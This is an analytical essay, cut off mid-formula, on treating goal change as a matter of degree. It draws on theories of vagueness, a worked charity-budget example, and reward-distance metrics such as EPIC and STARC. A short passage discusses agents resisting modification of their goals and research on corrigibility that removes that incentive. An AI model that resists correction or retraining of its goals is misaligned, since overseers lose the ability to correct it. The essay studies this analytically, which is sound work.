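# Goal change as a matter of degree: vagueness, distance between value systems, and resistance to modification

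## What it means for a goal to change by degrees

A goal is vague when some outcomes, or some ways of weighing one thing against another, neither clearly fit it nor clearly conflict with it. Most goals that people put into words are vague. A charity that means to spend "mainly on medicine, a good part on schooling and something on clean water" has ruled out many budgets without choosing one. If a new director then writes exact percentages into the charity's rules, she may have made the old goal precise or replaced it with a different one. Philosophers of vagueness disagree about whether a question like "Is this still the same goal?" must have a yes-or-no answer. Degree theories of vagueness allow the answer "partly", because the statement that the goal is still the same can have any degree of truth from 0 (plainly false) to 1 (plainly true).

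Vagueness is also a problem for the written rules given to AI systems. Constitutional AI trains a language model on a list of written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this does nothing about the vagueness of those principles, so it is doubtful how far a model is aligned with them in any new situation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows a procedure from American law that rewrites rules step by step to make them less ambiguous. This helps, but it does not settle whether the clearer rule is still the same rule. Unwritten goals are no more exact. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese and asks whether its goal is that piece or any cheese, and whether it would still run if it could eat the cheese only later. The mouse's behavior so far is consistent with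 several answers.

### Borderline cases and the heap

A borderline case of a word is something to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, where no measurement and no study of the word "tall" will settle whether he is tall. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, invents a word, "nice", that applies to numbers above 15 and not to numbers below 13. The definition leaves 14 open, so no further fact about 14 would settle whether it is nice.

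Words with borderline cases give rise to the sorites paradox, whose name comes from the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not, and if two do not, three do not. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the puzzle to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. Each step seems plausible because adding one grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into a heap. But the conclusion is false, so most philosophers hold that some step, or the logic linking the steps, is at fault.

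Goals can lead an agent through a series of small steps to an outcome it would want to undo. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman call a project vague when there is no definite moment at which it is complete, and they apply the idea to a puzzle from Warren Quinn. A person wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, and she receives 100,000 dollars each time she turns it up by an amount too small to feel. Each increase seems worth the money, but after enough of them she is in unbearable pain and would give back all the money to return to zero.

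*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post written in reply, questions whether goals like these are vague at all. Tenenbaum and Raffman's main example is writing a book, where it is vague what counts as good enough. The post argues that a writer wants the book to be better and to be finished sooner, and that both desires come in degrees without being vague. It allows an exception for whimsical desires, such as a child's longing on her first flight to be inside a cloud, since there may be no fact about whether she ever was in one. Spencer's *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* (2022) goes further and argues that it can be rational to care about something vague, such as truth, for its own sake, even if pain is worth such concern only when it is precise.

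The dispute matters less here because a goal can also be vague in its weights. Someone who simply wants more medicine, more schooling and more clean water still has to trade them off, and how much of one they would give up for another may be unsettled. According to the post, two goods may lack a precise rate of exchange, but this is "rough incomparability" and doesn't make either good vague. The example below requires only that the weights be unsettled.

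### Refinement and replacement

On Fine's theory, people can make a vague word precise in many acceptable ways, called admissible sharpenings. One sharpening of "bald" might draw the line at one number of hairs and another at a slightly different number, but a line that counted a hairless man as not bald would be inadmissible. Sharpening therefore settles open cases and leaves settled ones alone, which is how Fine distinguishes it from a "mere change in meaning". A vague sentence is true, on this theory, if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise.

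By the same test, a change to a goal is a refinement if it stays within the old goal's admissible sharpenings, and a replacement if it leaves them. A refinement therefore keeps everything the old goal clearly required.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, make a similar distinction in decision theory. They study the "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses", not the transformation of preferences. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they think harder about how it could be divided. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want suits both better than the vague compromise they had in mind. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility. An agent that could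 tell refinements from replacements would therefore have reason to seek refinements.

Their account adds a condition that Fine's test lacks. The value an agent now gives an option must equal the value it expects to give that option after refining its values. If every revision slightly reduced the weight of clean water, the condition would fail because the agent would know in advance which way its values would move, even though each reduction might stay inside the admissible range.

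### A budget for three causes

London and Mohseni let the values themselves change under reflection. Isaac Levi's earlier model, which they discuss, kept the values fixed and left only their relative weights unsettled. Levi's model is easier to compute with, and the running example uses it.

An agent divides one unit of money among medicine, schooling and clean water, in proportion to the weights it gives them. The central weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The goal is vague, however: schooling may weigh anything from 0.25 to 0.35, water anything from 0.05 to 0.20, and medicine takes the rest. Writing $m$, $s$ and $w$ for the three weights, the admissible sharpenings are

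$$\{(m,s,w) : 0.25 \le s \le 0.35,\quad 0.05 \le w \le 0.20,\quad m = 1 - s - w\}.$$

Medicine's weight is therefore between 0.45 and 0.70. Some statements about the budget are true on every sharpening, for instance that medicine gets the largest share and that water gets at least a twentieth. "Medicine gets more than half" is borderline because it is true at the central weights but false at (0.46, 0.34, 0.20), which is just as admissible.

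The weights cannot vary independently. Medicine can have a weight of 0.70 and schooling can have a weight of 0.35, but not both at once, because together they would exceed the whole budget. Fine calls such ties penumbral connections. In his example, a blob is on the border between pink and red, and we can draw the line so that the blob counts as either color but not both.

Now let someone alter the goal in one of two ways.

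| | Medicine | Schooling | Water | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central weights | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Admissible range | 0.45–0.70 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.05–0.20 | |
| Change A | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | refinement |
| Change B | 0.65 | 0.345 | 0.005 | replacement |

Change A is one of the admissible sharpenings, so everything that was clearly true of the old budget remains true. Change B keeps medicine and schooling within their ranges but cuts water from a tenth of the money to half a per cent, which is below its range. The claim that water gets at least a twentieth was clearly true of the old budget and is now false.

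### Why the two-way verdict looks too coarse

By the test above, if schooling stays at 0.3, setting water at 0.051 refines the goal and setting it at 0.049 replaces it, although the two differ by only 2,000 dollars on a budget of a million. Setting water at 0.199 also counts as refinement, although that is 148,000 dollars more than 0.051. Setting it at zero counts as replacement, just as 0.049 does.

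The example also gives rise to a sorites paradox. Lowering the water weight from 0.1 to Change B's 0.005 takes 95 steps of 0.001. No step seems big enough to turn one goal into another, and if none is, Change B leaves the goal the same. The two-way verdict avoids this conclusion by placing the change of goal at the 51st step, from 0.050 to 0.049, and so treats that step as different in kind from the 50th. On a degree view, each step makes the goal slightly less the same as the original, so weights of 0.051 and 0.049 are judged nearly alike.

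Fine comes close to this view when he writes that the identity of a language undergoing arbitrary changes of meaning is "a matter of degree" and depends on how much has changed. But he rejects numbers between 0 and 1 as truth-values because, he argues, using only such numbers would leave no way to express the fact that a man is a clear borderline case of "bald". He also doubts that a single scale makes sense for words like "chair" and "game", which depend on several dimensions at once. A goal with three weights also has several dimensions, so the same doubt applies, and anyone who defends a degree theory of goals needs to answer it.

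### What a defender of the sharp line can say

Any two-way division of a continuous range puts near neighbours on opposite sides of the line, so their closeness does not show that the line is unreal. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words in general have exact boundaries. They think the boundary of "heap", for example, depends on the whole pattern of speakers' use in a way that nobody can trace. For the budget, this would mean that some exact water weight marks the end of the old goal, and that 0.05 is at best a guess at it. This view keeps classical logic intact, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even its proponents find it intuitively implausible.

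Supervaluationists, who follow Fine, need no hidden boundary. On every admissible way of making "same goal" exact, the goal changes at one of the 95 steps, so it is true that some step changes the goal. But the step differs depending on how "same goal" is made exact, so it is not true of any particular step that it changes the goal. Critics find it odd that "some step changes the goal" can be true when no statement of the form "this step changes the goal" is true.

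The defender can also reply that the example simply stipulated 0.05, whereas Fine allows "admissible" itself to be vague. Suppose the floor for water lies somewhere between 0.04 and 0.06, but its exact position is indeterminate. Then 0.051 and 0.049 are both borderline, neither clearly a refinement nor clearly a replacement. This removes their opposite verdicts without using degrees of truth. But it creates new lines between clear and borderline cases, so that 0.061 gets a clear verdict while 0.059 is borderline. Those lines can be made vague too, and Fine sees no natural place to stop.

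A degree theory faces a similar objection. If every water weight has an exact degree of sameness, the theory draws infinitely many sharp lines instead of one, and Mark Sainsbury remarked of such theories that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers their proponents an analogy. One straight line is a bad model of a circle, but polygons model it better as they gain sides, even though no circle is a polygon. The analogy seems fair, but it only supports using exact degrees to model vague sameness, and gives no reason to think that any particular number is the right one.

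There are also practical reasons to keep a sharp line. Law relies on cutoffs, and a court may need one even where the facts vary smoothly. Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, argues for "smoothing" some of them. He complains that scholars dispute how to classify conduct without saying what consequences should follow from the classification. His complaint also applies to the budget, because opposite verdicts on 0.051 and 0.049 do little harm if they have similar consequences, but a great deal if the agent accepts one verdict and fights the other.

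### Three quantities that may come in degrees

"The goal changed by degrees" can describe how different the old and new goals are, how true it is that they are the same goal, or how strongly the agent resists the change.

The distance between two goals is a number that measures how much they differ. For example, changing the water weight from 0.10 to 0.12 moves it by a precise amount, 0.02. Someone who thinks that sameness is strictly a yes-or-no matter can still make sense of these distances.

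The degree of sameness is the degree to which it is true that the goal after the change is the same as the goal before it. This is not a probability, because an observer who knows every weight exactly, and so has no uncertainty, may still call the statement that the goal is the same 0.7 true. It is also not the inverse of distance. Change A moves all three weights, so the distance is above zero, yet by Fine's test it is wholly true that the goal is the same.

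Resistance is the effort or cost that the agent accepts to prevent the change.

Arguing from any one of these to another requires assuming continuity, meaning that a small enough change in the first makes only a small change in the second. Each such inference needs its own continuity assumption. The two-way verdict violates continuity between distance and sameness, because as water falls past 0.05, distance grows smoothly but sameness drops from 1 to 0. A degree theorist needs a principle that rules out this drop, such as Nicholas Smith's closeness, the principle that if two things are very similar in the respects relevant to a vague term, then the claims that the term applies to each are very similar in truth.

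Even under such a principle, resistance could change abruptly. An agent might tolerate every change that leaves its goal at least half the same and use all its resources to stop any other. Another agent might treat sameness as all-or-nothing and yet resist in proportion to the amount of money diverted from water. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that give an agent no incentive to preserve them, so an agent with such a goal might not resist even its complete replacement.

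The usual argument that agents protect their goals is that an agent with a new goal will tend to serve the old one worse. On this argument, resistance depends on how much the old goal would lose, which depends on the distance between the goals, not on whether they count as the same goal. Here again, a small change can have a large effect. Suppose an agent gives all its money to the cause with the greatest weight, instead of dividing it in proportion to the weights. If medicine has a weight of 0.451 and schooling 0.449, moving 0.002 from medicine to schooling would shift the entire budget to schooling.

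## Measuring the distance between two value systems

Change A and Change B are easy to compare because the example describes the goal by three weights. Most goals do not come with weights, and someone measuring how far a goal has moved may have only a ranking of outcomes, a table of scores, a record of behavior or a list of principles. Each of these leaves out something about the goal.

### What there is to compare

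The simplest way to describe a value system is as a ranking. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) defines an agent's value system as a weak order, which is a ranking with ties allowed, over its options. A ranking shows which of two options is better but not by how much. Two people can both rank a clinic above a school and a school above nothing, yet disagree about whether to give up a guaranteed school for an even chance of a clinic or nothing.

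Utility functions add the missing information by giving each option a number, but some properties of these numbers, such as their scale, are arbitrary. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example in which an agent scores options by $2x + y$, where $x$ and $y$ measure how well an option fits two values. Many functions can represent the same value system. For instance, $20x + 10y$ ranks all options in the same order as $2x + y$, so the distance between the two functions should be zero.

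Behavior is the easiest thing for an outsider to observe, but the same behavior can fit more than one goal. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, and the mistake shows only when A becomes unavailable and the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines the general problem of inferring an agent's objective from its actions, and shows that the same behavior typically fits several objectives.

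Written principles leave out how people apply them. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, therefore describe a value system by the weight of each value and a table of how well each option serves each value. In their example, four friends who all care about power, tradition and safety choose between a private car and car sharing. One friend rates the private car 7 out of 7 on every value and car sharing 1 out of 7, and another gives the reverse ratings. With identical weights, these two would still make opposite choices. This problem does not arise in the budget example, which assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as medicine, schooling or clean water.

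### Counting reversed pairs

Any measure of distance should meet a few basic conditions. A function $d$ that never goes below zero is a pseudometric if, for all $x$, $y$ and $z$,

$$d(x,x) = 0,\qquad d(x,y) = d(y,x),\qquad d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z).$$

The last condition, the triangle inequality, means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If a goal changes in 95 steps and each step has length 0.001, the goal ends up at most 0.095 from where it began. A metric must also assign a positive distance to any two different things, a requirement that a pseudometric drops, so a pseudometric can assign distance zero to $2x + y$ and $20x + 10y$.

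A simple measure of the distance between two rankings is the share of pairs that they put in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, a correlation used in statistics, equals 1 minus twice this share. Suppose a donor offers to fund one of four projects, and the agent scores each project by multiplying its benefits by the weights.

| Project | Benefits | Central weights | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
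| Clinic | 10 medicine | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| School | 10 schooling | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.45 |
| Well | 20 water | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| School nurse | 2 medicine, 1 schooling | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.645 |

The four projects form six pairs. Change A reverses none of them, so its distance from the central weights is 0. Change B puts the nurse above the well and keeps the order of the other five pairs, so its distance is 1/6. Reversing the whole ranking would give a distance of 1.

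The ranking distance changes in jumps. If the weight on schooling stays at 0.3 and medicine gains whatever weight water loses, the well and the nurse swap ranks as the water weight falls from 0.078 to 0.077. The distance then jumps from 0 to 1/6, although both weights are admissible sharpenings of the old goal. It stays at 1/6 as the water weight falls to zero. With more projects the jumps would be smaller, but the distance would still depend on which projects were listed.

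It also leaves out disagreements about risk. Consider an agent choosing between a guaranteed school and a 55 per cent chance of a clinic. At the central weights, the gamble is worth 3.3 and the school 3.0, so the agent gambles. After Change A, which leaves the ranking of all four projects the same, the gamble is worth 3.025 and the school 3.3, so the agent takes the school.

### Why subtracting the numbers misleads

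The most developed measures come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward from following it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If two reward functions rank all policies the same way, an agent has no reason to act differently under one than under the other.

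The obvious way to compare two reward functions is to subtract one from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) points out that this distance can be large when the two functions give the same ranking and small when they give opposite rankings. For example, multiplying the central scores in the table by 1,000 moves them thousands of points but leaves the ranking of projects unchanged. If we instead divide the scores by 1,000 and compare the result with its negative, no project's two scores differ by more than 0.012, but the two sets rank the projects in opposite orders.

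Two reward functions can also differ without ranking policies differently. For example, a designer might give a robot extra reward for entering a room and take it back when the robot leaves. More generally, the designer can choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long run, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the robot started, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Designers use this method, called potential shaping, to speed up learning. A distance computed by subtracting one reward function from the other would count it as a change of goal.

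### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to remove these harmless differences before measuring anything. The calculation begins by replacing each reward function with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn at random. If shaping adds a bonus for arriving at $s'$, it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s'$ to match, and the extra terms make these two changes cancel. Reward functions that differ only by shaping therefore have the same standard version.

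The remaining step is to take the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over some sample of possible steps, called the coverage distribution, and convert it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation does not depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by 1,000 does not change the distance. Perfect agreement gives a distance of 0, exact opposition gives 1, and unrelated rewards give about 0.71. A single choice among four projects involves no shaping, so the second formula applies directly to the scores in the table. The resulting distance is 0.08 for Change A and 0.19 for Change B, so it reflects the difference in Change A that the ranking distance did not capture.

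One of Gleave and colleagues' tests shows EPIC's advantage over comparing behavior. On a small grid, two reward functions called Path and Cliff have the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a lower-reward route to stay away from the edge, while the best policy under Path does not. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

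Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, which is how much the old goal loses when the agent does what is best by the new one. Let $R_1$ be the old reward function, $R_2$ the new one, and $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ the best policies for each. Then

$$J_1(\pi_1^*) - J_1(\pi_2^*) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2).$$

The basic version of the theorem requires a finite number of states and actions and a discount factor below 1. It also requires the coverage distribution to include every step that either best policy might take. $K$ measures how well the distribution covers these steps. The probability that either policy takes a step at any given time must be at most $K$ times that step's probability in the coverage distribution.

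The theorem supports one continuity claim, since the loss must shrink to nothing as the distance does. At ordinary distances it may guarantee very little. With even coverage, $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. On a ten-by-ten grid with four moves that is 40,000, and with $\gamma$ at 0.99 the distance is multiplied by up to 64 million times the size of the reward. (The budget has a much simpler bound.)

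Poor coverage can hide a large change. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that matches the true one except for a larger reward at one out-of-the-way spot. When they sampled steps from an expert, who never goes near that spot, the distance between the two rewards was 0.00005. When they mixed the expert's steps with random ones, it was 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage performed terribly by the true reward. The budget has the same weakness. Leaving the well out of the four projects lowers the distance for Change B from 0.19 to 0.02, below Change A at 0.07, because none of the remaining projects depends on water.

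### Soundness, completeness and STARC

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's theorem should not compare the agent's loss with the size of the reward function, $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$, because that size can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. They prefer to measure the loss as a fraction of the gap between what the best and worst policies earn.

They call a pseudometric sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the new reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

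$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2).$$

A small distance then guarantees a small loss. The condition covers any pair of policies, so it applies whether the agent has fully or only partly optimised the new reward.

Completeness guarantees the reverse, that a large distance means a large loss is possible. A pseudometric is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two reward functions, the new reward ranks some pair of policies in this way and the loss for that pair is at least $L$ times the same product. It must also put two reward functions at distance zero if each gives all policies equal value. Without completeness, a measure could assign a large distance to a change that makes no difference.

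EPIC is neither sound nor complete by these definitions. Skalse and colleagues prove that some reward functions rank all policies in the same order in every environment and still have an EPIC distance above zero. They also examine the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), a 2022 successor to EPIC that accounts for how the environment responds to actions. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions differ only on steps that cannot happen, but the DARD distance between them is still above zero.

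Their own measures, the Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC metrics, follow the same plan as EPIC but remove more:

1. Replace $R$ with a standard version $c(R)$ that removes shaping and also any difference in how a step's reward depends on chance. A step that pays 2 or 0 on the toss of a coin becomes the same as one that always pays 1.
2. Divide $c(R)$ by its size, unless it is zero everywhere, so that scale no longer counts.
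3. Measure the distance between the two results with an ordinary metric.

One way to carry out the first step is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$ and work out $V^\pi(s)$, the reward it would go on to collect from each state. The standard version is then

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

averaged over the states $S'$ that action $a$ might lead to. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start.

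Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete, and that it gives zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They also prove that any two sound and complete pseudometrics stay within fixed multiples of each other. If changes shrink toward zero on one such measure, they therefore do so on all of them, so a degree theory of goals can claim that sameness varies continuously with distance without depending on the choice of measure. But two measures can give different sizes for the same change, and can even differ on which of two changes is larger, so a distance of 0.1 has no meaning apart from the measure used.

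### A jump at indifference

A sound distance cannot be continuous in the reward values. Multiplying a reward function and its negative by a small positive factor $\varepsilon$ brings their values as close together as one likes. But unless all policies have the same value under the function, the best policy under one is the worst under the other, so switching from one to the other can lose the whole difference in value between the best and worst policies. By the definition of soundness, the distance between the two scaled functions is therefore at least $1/U$, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

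An agent that hardly cares which option it gets can therefore cross a large distance through a tiny change in its preferences, by passing through complete indifference. No sound measure can avoid this. The large distance is appropriate if the agent will act on its slightest preference, since its behavior really does reverse. It is a fault when the aim is to measure how much the agent cares, because dividing by size removes that information.

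Metrics also differ in whether they count disagreements about outcomes that cannot happen. EPIC does not depend on how the environment works, which Gleave and colleagues consider an advantage because steps that are impossible in training may become possible later. STARC metrics do depend on the environment. In a region where nobody can supply clean water, a STARC metric would put zero distance between a charity that still values providing it and one that has dropped it from its goals, as long as both weigh medicine against schooling in the same way. That is the right result for measuring how much the change will set back the old goal in that region, but it seems wrong for judging whether the charity still has the same goal.

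### How well the distances work in practice

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 pseudometrics on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, and checked how closely each followed the actual loss. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC metric. When they kept EPIC's standard version of each reward function but measured size and distance differently, the correlation fell to 0.052.

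In larger environments, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimate can be poor. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped version of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for an unrelated reward and 1.71 for the reversed one, so the order was correct although the values were not. Anyone who used the 0.90 estimate to decide whether the goal had changed at all would have wrongly concluded that it had.

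*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, still presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as the main work on such distances. Newer research deals mostly with missing data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, while an agent that can only move to a neighboring square will try fewer than 400. EPIC and DARD are highly sensitive to unsampled steps. STARC does better against the actual loss but needs the values $V^\pi$, which take a lot of computation in large environments. Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds terms to EPIC's standard version to tolerate gaps. In their experiments, rewards from the same agent came out more alike under this measure than under the earlier ones, and rewards from different agents came out less alike.

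Researchers disagree about how well a reward function's distance from the true reward predicts an agent's performance. Gleave and colleagues trained agents in a maze on four learned reward functions. The two at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced nearly expert agents, and the two at 0.57 and 0.78 produced bad ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, found no such pattern.

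*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) had language models write and revise reward functions for simulated robots. On one set of robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance between these rewards and the benchmark's own reward was 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Within tasks, however, distance was almost uncorrelated with score (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another). This is compatible with the maze result, because the maze experiment compared very good rewards with very bad ones, whereas the robot rewards were all moderately close. EPIC's theorem also concerns the best possible policies, while a robot's score depends on how easily it can learn from a given reward in a limited time.

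### How far the budget moved

The budget needs none of this machinery, because its weights always add up to 1 and scale cannot mislead. A natural distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights:

$$d(x,y) = \tfrac12\big(|m_x - m_y| + |s_x - s_y| + |w_x - w_y|\big).$$

For Change A this is half of 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02, or 0.05. For Change B it is half of 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.095, or 0.095. Halving avoids counting the same money twice, once in the cause that loses it and once in the cause that gains it. The result is the share of the budget that moves to a different cause. In a budget of one million dollars, that is $50,000 for Change A and $95,000 for Change B.

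This formula treats a dollar taken from water the same as a dollar taken from medicine. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues divide each difference by 1 minus the agent's weight for that value before squaring it, so a change counts for more in a value the agent already weights heavily. Under their formula, Change B's shift of 0.05 in medicine counts for more than its cut of 0.095 in water. Someone who thinks nearly abolishing a cause is worse than trimming a large one could instead measure proportional changes, by which water loses 95 per cent of its weight.

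A bigger difficulty is that the distance is measured from the central weights, although the old goal was vague and did not single them out. The weights (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) are an admissible sharpening of that goal, yet they lie 0.15 from the center, while Change B lies only 0.095 from it. Measured this way, some refinements count as larger changes than a replacement.

### Vague goals as sets

A better comparison treats the old goal as the set of all admissible ways to make it precise. *A Constraint Opinion Model* (Gadducci, Olarte and Valencia, 2025) does something similar for opinions. It represents them by constraints such as "at most 42" instead of single numbers, and defines a distance between constraints to measure how polarised a group is.

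For goals, let $O$ be the set of old sharpenings and $N$ the set of new ones. The directed Hausdorff distance from $N$ to $O$ is

$$h(N,O) = \max_{x \in N}\; \min_{y \in O}\; d(x,y).$$

It equals the greatest distance from any new sharpening to the nearest old one. Change A is a single point inside the old set, so its distance is 0. Change B has a water weight of 0.005, and every old sharpening has at least 0.05, so returning to the old set requires moving at least 0.045 of the budget. Moving exactly that much from medicine to water gives (0.605, 0.345, 0.05), which is admissible, so the distance is 0.045.

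| Measure | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reversed pairs, four projects | 0 | 0.17 |
| Correlation distance, four projects | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Half the sum of weight differences | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Directed distance from the old sharpenings | 0 | 0.045 |

The directed distance is 0 for every refinement and increases with how far a replacement goes from the old set. With schooling at 0.3, the distance is 0 for a water weight of 0.051, 0.001 for a weight of 0.049, and 0.05 for a weight of zero. There is still a sharp line between refinement and replacement, but the distance no longer jumps when a goal crosses it. By the triangle inequality, moving a precise goal by some amount changes its distance from the old set by at most that amount.

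The value of $h$ depends on the order of the two sets. Suppose the charity narrows its goal, so that schooling may weigh 0.28 to 0.32 and water 0.10 to 0.15. Every sharpening in the new set $N$ was already in the old set $O$, so $h(N,O) = 0$. But the old sharpening (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) is 0.08 from the nearest one in $N$, and no other old sharpening is further away, so $h(O,N) = 0.08$. $h(N,O)$ measures how far the new goal goes beyond the old one, and $h(O,N)$ measures how much freedom the charity has given up.

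This asymmetry means that $h$ is not a pseudometric. Gleave and colleagues count the same property against one of the two simpler measures they built as baselines for EPIC. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) works with a weaker notion, premetrics, which need only put each thing at distance zero from itself, because some useful measures of difference meet no stronger condition. An asymmetric measure suits a change of goal, because the change has a before and an after, and undoing a refinement is not itself a refinement. If the charity widened its narrowed goal again, it would admit budgets that the narrowed goal had ruled out, and the directed distance would be 0.08. A symmetric measure, such as the larger of the two directed distances, makes more sense for comparing two people, since neither has the original goal.

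The directed distance is also easy to exploit. Someone who wants to deprive clean water of resources can set its weight to 0.05, the lowest admissible value, without increasing the distance, even though water then receives half of what it would at the central weights. Anyone who thinks the middle of the range represents the old goal better than its edges will need to add something to the measure.

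The distance also depends on where the edges are. If the floor for water could be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.06, Change B's distance is between 0.035 and 0.055. Moving the floor by 0.01 changes the distance by 0.01, but the same shift could reclassify a change that sets water's weight to 0.049 from a replacement to a refinement.

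## Turning a distance into a degree of truth

A distance measures how far a goal has moved, but not how true it is that the goal is still the same. Turning the distance into a degree of truth requires a scale of truth and a rule that assigns each distance a point on that scale.

### The scale from 0 to 1

In 1920 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz published a logic with one value between true and false, and he later allowed any number of them. Smith explains in *Many-Valued Logics* (2010) that with five values, a statement can be true to degree 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. With infinitely many, it can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, whose members can belong to them to any degree in the same range, and in 1969 Joseph Goguen used degrees to analyse vague concepts and the sorites paradox.

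Łukasiewicz calculated the truth value of a statement's negation by subtracting the statement's truth value from 1, so if "the goal is the same" is 0.75 true, "the goal is not the same" is 0.25 true. Smith points out that this rule requires a meaningful distance between truth values. In the systems that Emil Post proposed in 1921, the values only have an order, so one statement can be truer than another but not by any particular amount. An order alone is not enough for a degree theory of goals, because such a theory must allow two statements to be nearly equally true.

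More information can settle a probability but not a degree of truth. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin to decide whether to leave the charity's goal alone or tell it to spend everything on opera, and seals the decision in an envelope. The probability that the goal is the same is 0.5 until someone opens the envelope. If the charity instead gets new weights that make its goal half the same, someone who has read them has nothing left to find out, and it is still only half true that the goal is the same.

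Smith (2008) holds in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* that a person's confidence in a statement should equal the degree of truth they expect it to have. If a goal undergoes one of two equally likely changes, one leaving it 0.8 the same and the other 0.4, a person should be 0.6 confident that the goal is the same. Someone who knows for certain that the statement is 0.6 true should have the same confidence, so one can't tell from the figure whether more information would help. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book, describes a rival reading of the same numbers, on which an ideal judge of a statement that is 0.6 true would be disposed to accept it 60 per cent of the time and to deny it otherwise.

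### Closeness

Smith's closeness principle applies to any vague predicate F, such as "is tall" or "is the same goal as the original". For any two things $a$ and $b$, it requires that

$$a \sim_F b \;\Rightarrow\; [\![Fa]\!] \sim_T [\![Fb]\!],$$

where $\sim_F$ means "very similar in the respects relevant to F", the double brackets stand for a statement's degree of truth, and $\sim_T$ means "very similar in truth".

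Let $S(x)$ be the degree to which goal $x$ is the same as the original. Closeness means that two nearly identical goals must have nearly equal values of $S$. This continuity assumption rules out a drop in $S$ from 1 to 0 as water falls past 0.05.

The principle puts no number on "very similar". One way to supply a number is to limit how steeply sameness can fall:

$$|S(x) - S(y)| \le k\, d(x,y),$$

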